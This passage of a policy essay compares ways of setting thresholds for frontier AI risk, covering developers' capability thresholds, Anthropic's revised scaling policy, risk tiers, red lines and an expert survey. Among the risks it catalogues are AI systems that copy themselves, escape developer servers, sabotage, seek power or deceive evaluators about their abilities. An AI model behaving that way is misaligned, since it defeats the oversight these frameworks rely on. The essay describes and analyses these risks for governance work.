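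The April assessment probably started from assumptions close to SaferAI's. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, a Tech Policy Press article by the Berkeley team that produced the earlier guide for general-purpose models, called for standards that include "unacceptable-risk criteria". If the April assessors used that guide, as seems likely, they were also checking whether companies define which risks are unacceptable.

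The main finding on risk management in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is that evidence for the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". This applies equally to the capability thresholds that SaferAI criticises and to the tolerances, paired indicators and risk officers for which SaferAI awards points. The report doesn't rate companies, and its section on risk management is meant only to describe current practice. It has some ties to SaferAI, as Murray is one of its co-authors and Yoshua Bengio, who leads it, endorsed SaferAI's first ratings.

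## Why developers rely on capability thresholds

Few developers have responded directly to SaferAI's scores, but developers do give reasons for using capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the fullest explanation. In its February brief, it concedes to the researchers that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society and could provide a firmer basis for decisions once there are robust ways to estimate risk. Until then, it favours capability thresholds as a "compromise", because capabilities are more closely related to harm than the number of training operations and easier to measure than the probability of harm.

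GovAI also wants companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The disagreement is over whether companies should already define a limit on risk and use it to set those thresholds.

### A capability test, then a judgement about risk

Most frameworks apply two kinds of threshold in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling" capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company adds safeguards and asks whether the model is now safe enough to release or train further. In mid-2025 five companies worded that standard as follows:

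| Company | Standard for going ahead |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by stopping malicious users from reliably drawing out the ability |
| Anthropic | A "Safeguards Assessment" verifies that the company has adequately mitigated the risks |
| Meta | The model's rating ("Moderate", "High" or "Critical") in the planned form of release |
| Microsoft | Mitigations "effectively reduce potential harms" in tests before deployment |
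| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

All five standards concern risk, and none includes a number. The Forum explains that companies judge risk by combining capability tests with estimates of how well the safeguards will work and how resilient society is. Developers that rely on capability thresholds therefore judge risk as well, and the threshold determines when they have to do so.

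Companies make that judgement in different ways. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, identifies threat scenarios that would produce them, and looks for abilities "essential to enabling" a scenario, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology. Its rating also depends on whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or a freely downloadable model, so the same abilities could receive different ratings. The Forum's brief suggests that thresholds based on outcomes could link capability thresholds to risk thresholds.

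OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, which covers the severity half of a risk threshold but not the likelihood half. NVIDIA, which was not among the Forum's members, multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. This looks most like a risk estimate, but scores on a scale can't be multiplied as if they were probabilities. If each step on the likelihood and severity scales stood for a tenfold increase, for example, a danger scoring 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood would have ten times the expected harm of one scoring 2 for both, yet the product of the two scores would be the same. The method can help a company sort its dangers, but it can't establish that any of them is below an acceptable level.

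### Measuring abilities before release

A company can test a model on thousands of tasks before any customer uses it, and outsiders can repeat the tests, but no test can measure the probability of an epidemic. The Forum describes reliably estimating risk for such systems as complex and imprecise, since the same model has many uses and the skills that help a drug developer are similar to those that help a poisoner.

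Anthropic has used capability triggers longer than any other developer, and its experience weakens this argument. When explaining why it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

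Anthropic had run into the same difficulty earlier. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise number, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are even harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it admitted that ruling this out now required more subjective assessment than it would like.

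*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met the threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on any current model. A document dated one day earlier concluded that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

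Testers can't check that threshold by giving a model tasks, because it requires an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Capability thresholds have a large advantage over risk thresholds for narrow skills, like solving hacking challenges, and a much smaller one for broad abilities. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold, it added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. A developer could treat an uncertain risk estimate the same way by acting on the highest risk in the estimated range.

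### Numbers that look more precise than they are

Developers also worry that a probability would imply more knowledge than anyone has. The Forum points out that estimates in nuclear engineering often rest on records of how often components fail. Numerical estimates for frontier AI are often expert opinion, so a company that announced a 0.3 percent yearly chance of disaster would be presenting a guess as a measurement.

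This is a good reason to publish a range instead of a single figure, but not to publish words alone. The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still state conclusions in the kind of words that Campos objected to in 2023. One describes severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about as "very unlikely", and another describes harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

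Suppose one reader takes the phrases in these headings to mean a 1 percent chance that the flaw exists and a 75 percent chance that Anthropic's protections would contain it. The chance of an uncontained flaw is then 0.25 percent. Another reader could just as correctly take them to mean 5 percent and 55 percent, which gives 2.25 percent, nine times as much.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objects to talk of odds for a different reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. A risk threshold doesn't assume fixed odds, however. The risk estimate applies to a model with particular safeguards, and it falls when the developer improves them.

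### Telling engineers what to build

A capability threshold lets a company plan. The Forum values the "if-then" structure because it gives a concrete condition for strengthening safeguards, so companies don't spend on them years too early or start building them too late.

This argument has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic wanted its policy to act as a "forcing function", a rule that makes an organisation do important work it might otherwise put off. To meet the ASL-3 standard, which the company activated in May 2025, its engineers developed classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy created the incentive for this work, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its announcement. The safeguards exist, but these claims about the policy's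 influence are the company's own.

The researchers can accept all of this, because both GovAI and SaferAI would keep capability triggers and pair them with safeguards. Their reply is about where to set the triggers. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later the company downgraded this trigger to a checkpoint for further testing. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought those abilities required ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it first considered. Anthropic might have found the problem sooner with an explicit risk model, although in 2023 such a model would have rested on very little evidence.

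Triggers also stop being useful for planning once the safeguards are several generations away. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so its engineers knew what to build for the next level but little about what came after it.

### Attackers, defences and missing failure data

Much of the risk from misuse depends on attackers and defences that a developer can't observe, but it can examine its own model. The Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where risk managers deal mainly with unintentional failures. Attackers, unlike faulty parts, change their methods when defences improve.

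But these unknowns also affect where a capability threshold belongs. A threshold for helping people with basic technical training makes sense only if enough of them would try to use the help. The Forum includes society's resilience among the factors companies weigh before going ahead. SaferAI's method requires the developer to write down the assumed number of attackers, so an intelligence agency or a criminologist can correct it. Developers also have some information of their own. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, include threat intelligence and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks.

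The lack of failure data is a stronger argument for capability thresholds. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had no past disasters to count, but it could combine the failure rates of a reactor's parts. A general-purpose model has no such parts, and the Forum warns that it may fail in ways with no precedent. Ordinary cybercrime has at least yearly loss figures, so a rough limit on added damage is feasible there sooner than for epidemics or loss of control. This difference in data supports using different methods for different dangers, but it doesn't show that capability thresholds are in the right place, since developers had no failure data when they chose those either.

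The Forum adds that companies shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable. It wants public debate and a range of stakeholders to shape the trade-off between risks and benefits. GovAI and SaferAI agree that regulators have more right than companies to set limits, but would have companies set their own in the meantime.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The biggest change in any developer's position came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Earlier versions paired capability thresholds with sets of required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept risk at acceptable levels.

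This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But GovAI researchers Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. At first, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

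Version 3.0 removes the implied pause. Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would overtake it, the same assumption Campos criticized in the "white knight clause".

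Anthropic gives three further reasons. Ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

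Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the company's reasoning further in his own post. According to Williams and Freund, one justification was that declaring a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk. This isn't evidence that the company ever understated a result, but it matters for the researchers' proposals because a numerical limit with an automatic halt would create the same incentive.

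### What Anthropic will do alone, and what it asks of everyone

The new policy lists four capability thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
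| AI significantly helps expert teams to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| AI has enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't do this |
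| AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic alignment checks, better internal red teaming and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

The recommendations in the industry column are demanding. The last would require a developer to restrict even its chief executive's ability to get around the rules on using its models. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It prefers arguments to fixed lists of controls, which it now considers "overly rigid" for future models.

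Three of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay development if necessary. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

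A Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports replace the old structure. The Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision.

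If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions.

### GovAI's assessment and the later amendments

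Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguard, and they value the Risk Reports' coverage of models that only its staff use.

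Williams and Freund worry that declaring the risk unacceptable in a published report while justifying release would attract far less attention than a pause, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the reports and roadmaps. Anthropic also dropped some specific duties, such as producing an "affirmative case" that it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The new policy has no threshold at that level. Williams and Freund think the company could have made more promises of its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if collective action is the problem.

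In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a list of Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model.

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the AI research threshold refers to doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, and stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint about self-assessment. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)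 took effect on 8 July.

The roadmap has produced some checkable results. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Outsiders still have to trust this assessment, because Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

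### Whether case-by-case arguments concede the point

Anthropic has moved closer to the researchers' view of what a developer should argue about. Its recommended standard for the industry is that attackers should not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". GovAI's suggested limit has the same form, but with X damage in place of "catastrophic" and Y percentage points in place of "significantly". Anthropic's Risk Reports must also include an estimate of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In 2025, SaferAI's assessors found no company estimating this risk with numbers. Anthropic states its conclusions mostly in words rather than numbers, but readers can now follow and dispute its reasoning.

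Anthropic still does not set a risk limit in advance. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the executives who want to release a model first read the assessment and then decide whether the benefits justify the risk. GovAI expects motivated reasoning in this situation. The acceptable level of risk can also rise as rivals' models become more dangerous, because Anthropic may rely on the marginal risk its own models add. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", where many models each add a little risk and together add a lot. It also warns that fixed baselines could hold back a careful company while careless ones proceed.

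Anthropic's reasons are strongest against SaferAI's proposal, under which a company that exceeds its limit must stop, and much weaker against a published limit with milder consequences. Competition explains why a company might refuse to promise that it will always stay below a certain level of risk, but not why it can't state what level it would consider acceptable. Anthropic already plans to report any gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. If its estimated risk exceeded its limit, it could report that too, and require the board and the Trust to approve any decision to continue.

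Amodei now proposes legislation that would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. His company won't promise such a stop on its own. Regulators would need a way to decide which risks are unacceptable, and Anthropic's policy doesn't include a figure they could use.

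## Proposals based on severity, risk tiers and prohibitions

A regulator could block dangerous models without setting a maximum probability of harm. It could base decisions on how severe the harm could be, sort models into tiers with different requirements, or prohibit some uses and behaviours. Researchers have developed all three approaches, partly because they doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities well enough.

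### Berkeley's eight intolerable risks

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and four colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only AI capabilities that people could misuse. After a workshop and written comments, they added harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination.

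| Risk | A model is past the threshold if it... |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful for an attack than sources such as the internet and technical manuals |
| Cyberattacks | can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or puts previously unaffected targets within attackers' reach |
| Autonomy | can copy itself, escape its developer's servers, or substantially speed up AI research |
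| Persuasion and manipulation | beats existing techniques for stealing identities, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxic content | produces illegal content on request, or has strong links to large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | shows more bias than industry standards allow and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
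| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace many jobs without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups destitute |

Testers can check several of these thresholds before release, such as whether a model can copy itself. The last is much harder to apply in advance because a developer would have to forecast both unemployment and the government's response to it. Yet Raman and colleagues want thresholds to prevent harm rather than respond to it.

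They suggest a figure only for discrimination. They compare outcomes between demographic groups and treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a sign of little disparity. If a lender using the model approved 60 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent from another, the ratio would be 0.75, below that range.

Ideally, each threshold would also include a likelihood. The paper offers templates for this, such as a y percent acceleration of machine learning with a z percent increase in the likelihood of losing control, but leaves the values blank. Where nobody can estimate the likelihood, the authors set the threshold cautiously. They accept, for example, that a novice's knowledge of weapons might be tolerable if novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Since no reliable estimate of that chance exists, they base the threshold on the model's usefulness, in effect assuming that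 the later steps of an attack might well succeed.

They add several margins of safety:

- Developers should place the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe".
- For a model that anyone can download, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert.
- Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can get around almost all of them.
- A developer that has examined fewer ways of causing harm should apply a stricter limit.

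As an invented example, suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' scores on a relevant laboratory task by 12 points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 20, and the threshold is 15 points. The average is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. The Berkeley researchers allow a developer to compare either the average or the upper end with the threshold, but say that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to a larger study.

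The recommendation's weak point is its definition of "substantial" as greater than detectable. A trial with 5,000 participants can detect a much smaller effect than a trial with 50, so the definition depends on the size of the trial, and two developers could follow the recommendation but stop at very different levels of danger.

Raman and her colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. But they place thresholds well short of the intolerable outcome, so crossing one doesn't always have to stop development and may only require more risk management.

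### Oxford's risk tiers

A risk tier is a band of expected harm for which a developer or regulator has decided in advance which safeguards are necessary. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for AI, drawing on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Its 15 authors include four people from SaferAI and Schuett of GovAI.

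They suggest four tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and want each to be quantified. For example, they say an 85 percent chance of a relatively insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95 percent chance might be unacceptable, while for a serious harm the figures might be 1 percent and 5 percent.

The example doesn't specify a time period or the size of the harms, but its percentages limit how large a serious harm can be relative to an insignificant one. If an insignificant harm costs $1 million, a single cutoff on expected harm has to lie between $850,000 and $950,000. A serious harm must then cost between $17 million and $95 million, because a 1 percent chance of it has to fall below the cutoff and a 5 percent chance above it. That is far below the billion-dollar threshold for catastrophe in American state law. A tier system for extreme harms such as epidemics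 would need much smaller percentages. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable.

Caputo and his co-authors use numbers only where the evidence allows it. They propose three methods, in order of preference:

1. *Estimates of likelihood and severity.* These suit cyberattacks, where companies already report incidents and minor harms will probably appear before major ones.
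2. *Scenarios.* Where numbers are impossible, experts choose a set of representative harmful scenarios. The complete scenario marks the top tier, and partial versions mark the lower ones.
3. *Capabilities.* If scenarios don't work either, the tiers depend on what the model can do.

They think that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate, and that damage to fundamental rights may never be measurable on a numerical scale.

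Under the scenario method, if a model enters the top tier only after the whole scenario has happened, the classification comes too late to prevent it. If the model enters the tier when the scenario becomes possible, someone still has to estimate how likely the scenario is, even if they express the estimate in words rather than numbers.

A developer would classify a model several times, and its tier could change each time. As in SaferAI's process, the developer would forecast the model's abilities before training and use the forecast to assign a preliminary tier. It would then test the model at checkpoints during training, after training, and again after adding safeguards, which could move the model down a tier.

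A model could also move up a tier after release without being changed. Suppose a higher tier starts at 0.5 expected successful attacks a year and a model is estimated at 0.3. If someone publishes a jailbreak that doubles the number of attackers who get useful help, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the model needs more safeguards. The same could happen if a skilled criminal group appeared, or if users found software tools that made the model more capable. Of these three changes, a capability threshold would reflect only the software tools.

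Caputo and colleagues propose that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute supply the information about attackers. They also propose safety buffers at the tier boundaries, which would be larger where measurement is poor and also larger in the higher tiers. Developers would need stronger evidence to shrink a buffer in the higher tiers than in the lower ones.

The memo leaves open who chooses the safeguards. A company could choose any combination that reduces the estimated risk enough, or a regulator could make certain safeguards compulsory in each tier. Letting companies choose encourages cheaper and better safeguards, but it relies on their own estimates of how well each one works. The memo suggests that compulsory safeguards may be better while the science of making those estimates is young, particularly for protecting models against theft. It adds that a sufficiently capable model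 belongs in the unacceptable tier, whatever its developer does, if attackers can remove its safeguards.

### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This definition doesn't depend on estimates of probability. According to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), more than 200 prominent figures signed the call at its launch in September 2025, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

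The campaign gives examples but endorses no particular red line. A more specific list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- "unduly" increase its own power and influence;
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
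- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these.

Red lines are modelled on the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rather than manage their risks. Supporters of the call for red lines argue that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders, so they could at least agree on these. A prohibition also lets governments avoid arguing over how many expected deaths are acceptable. Ahmet Üzümcü, who signed the call, used to run the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

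The comparison with weapons bans is strongest where the prohibited thing is easy to recognise. An inspector can tell whether an army has landmines, but an increase in people's ability to design weapons is harder to judge. Search engines and textbooks both increase that ability a little, so a ban on any increase would cover them too. The Beijing scientists' red line avoids this by prohibiting only AI that "substantially" increases the ability, which makes it a capability threshold with a cutoff as undefined as the companies' "meaningful uplift".

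*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, proposes a way to draw red lines where behaviour varies by degree. Policymakers would describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then study cases in between until little ambiguity remained. The article suggests that self-replication suits this method because it involves identifiable actions, but acknowledges that power-seeking is harder. Its attempted definition of power-seeking, an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", still relies on the vague word "substantially".

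Prohibitions on behaviour are also harder to comply with than prohibitions on use. A government can obey a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons by not giving it the authority. But a developer can't just decide that its model will never help someone make a biological weapon, because that depends on how the model answers millions of people, some of them trying to trick it. The OECD article therefore asks developers to show with "high confidence" that their models will comply, and compares them with nuclear operators, who must show that failure is extremely improbable. This turns the absolute prohibition into a very low limit on probability.

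Testing alone can't establish such a limit. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million test conversations with no failures. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like those in the test, while attackers search for unusual ones. The article accepts that developers of today's language models probably can't provide the proof, and concludes that they should redesign their systems. Its red lines on behaviour would therefore keep current models off the market if applied strictly.

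### How legal texts mix the forms

The EU AI Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, and treats a model's reach, such as availability to 10,000 business users, as one sign of systemic risk. Its code of practice relies on acceptance criteria that companies write themselves. The code's second draft asked companies to state when they would stop because they couldn't keep risk below "an unacceptable level", and the third called for risk tiers. California's law defines catastrophe by severity but not likelihood. According to Jackson and colleagues, it covers any risk that "could plausibly contribute" to a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and requires developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

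### What the surveyed experts favoured

Researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford put most of these forms to experts in autumn 2024 and published the results the following August as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part, or 44 percent, and 116 finished. (The paper's flowchart also shows 55 who didn't finish, which would make 171.)

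The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average they supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01) almost equally, and were close to neutral on compute thresholds (0.28). They wanted these types to serve different purposes rather than compete:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
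| Developers should pause if they cross a red line | 1.27 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A model that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |

The last two rows are closer to GovAI's position than to SaferAI's, since the experts mildly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk and, on average, did not support an automatic ban. They were also less sure than developers that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They agreed to about the same extent that the limits of model testing make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21) and that unreliable estimates make risk thresholds hard to set (1.23).

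Private-sector respondents were, on average, neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents were in favour (0.70). This gap fits the dispute between developers and researchers, but the comparison may include only 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, because the five averages reported for each group are multiples of one-twelfth and one thirty-third respectively.

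The sample also limits what the overall averages can show. Most invitations went to people who already advise the OECD on AI policy, and about 61 percent of those who gave a location live in the United States, Britain or France. The researchers didn't ask respondents whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have implied that they are. Schuett, the lead author, had co-written GovAI's paper in favour of risk thresholds. The survey defined a red line as an unacceptable capability "regardless of mitigations", so the rating of 1.01 doesn't measure support for bans on uses such as mass surveillance.

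A parallel public consultation drew 45 self-selected participants, so it represents the public even less well. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey is reasonable evidence that policy specialists accept several kinds of threshold together, but weak evidence about which kind works best.

### What an outsider can check

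The experts rated the statement about verification by outsiders higher than any other, and the forms of threshold differ considerably in what an outsider can verify.

| Form | What an outsider can check | What stays a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity definition | Whether a harm that has occurred was large enough | Whether a model is likely to cause one |
| Berkeley's thresholds | Whether tests show the ability, given access to the model | How much help is "substantial" |
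| Numerical risk tier | Whether the developer used the safeguards for its tier, and whether its calculation holds up | The number of attackers and their chance of success |
| Scenario tier | Whether the developer described the scenarios in advance | How close a model is to one |
| Prohibited use | Whether anyone has put a system to that use | Borderline cases |
| Prohibited behaviour | Whether a tester can produce the behaviour even once | Whether it will never happen |

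A prohibition on behaviour is easy to enforce after a recorded failure, since one failure is enough to show a violation, but a clean test record doesn't prove compliance. A severity definition works well for deciding which accidents a company must report, but it gives an inspector little to measure before an accident. Of the three approaches, risk tiers open the most of a developer's reasoning to criticism, provided that the developer publishes its inputs.

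Most of these checks also need information that only the developer has. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that governments, universities and civil society groups should therefore help set thresholds as well as verify them, as independent bodies do for food and medicines. They don't count industry initiatives as independent, because leading developers provide nearly all of the funding. Their own example relies on a developer's disclosure. Google reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks in March 2025, and that it thought a revised version might reach the threshold itself within months.

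## How to state the number: units, time periods, baselines and totals

An outsider can hold a developer to a numerical limit only if the wording settles what the number counts. "No more than 1 percent" could mean 1 percent a year or over a model's life, for one company or the whole industry, in total or on top of the existing risk. These choices can change what a developer may do by a factor of ten or more while the figure stays the same. (Unless a source is named, the figures in the examples below are invented.)

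### Deaths, dollars or events

Koessler and colleagues list deaths, injuries and economic damage as possible units of harm, along with events that could lead to harm, such as a group acquiring a biological weapon. The likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the deaths that might follow, but it is harder to decide what likelihood to accept. Suppose a limit allows a 2 percent yearly chance that a group acquires a weapon. That limit allows a 0.1 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths if one acquisition in 20 leads to that many, and a 1 percent yearly chance if one in two does.

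Whether an attack counts as a catastrophe can also depend on whether its harm is measured in deaths or dollars. An attack that kills 100 people and destroys $100 million of property is well past California's threshold of 50 deaths but far below its alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage. Converting the deaths into money at the roughly $8 million per life that Righetti's estimate implies still brings the total to only about $900 million, so a company with a limit written only in dollars might not have to count the attack.

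A limit can also protect each individual or the population as a whole. Many regulators cap the yearly risk to any one person at one in a million. That works for a nuclear plant, where US regulators apply the limit to people living within one mile. But a popular AI model could expose everyone in the world, and that risk would mean about 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Because an individual limit can still allow many deaths, regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For US nuclear plants, that limit covers everyone within 50 miles, but Koessler and her co-authors think an AI limit may need no geographic boundary, since a cyberattack can hit a target anywhere.

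### One number or a curve

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period, and the risk tiers of Caputo and colleagues also depend on expected harm. If outcome i has probability p<sub>i</sub> and causes harm h<sub>i</sub>, the expected harm is

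E[H] = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × h<sub>i</sub>

A 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion. An economy can budget for the $1 billion loss, but a $100 billion loss could bankrupt insurers and shut down essential services.

SaferAI's template states the probability, X percent, separately from the damages, $Y. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its method, $Y refers to "annual damages", so ten attacks of $60 million each in one year would breach a $500 million limit, though none would breach the same limit applied to single events.

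A limit on the chance of exceeding one level of harm doesn't restrict smaller harms or distinguish between larger ones. If the limit is a 1 percent chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, a model that is certain to cause $9 billion in damage every year complies, and so does one with a 0.9 percent chance of causing $10 trillion.

A curve solves this by giving a separate limit for each size of harm:

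P(H ≥ x) ≤ L(x), for every x

The table applies three points on such a curve to the two losses that have the same expected value.

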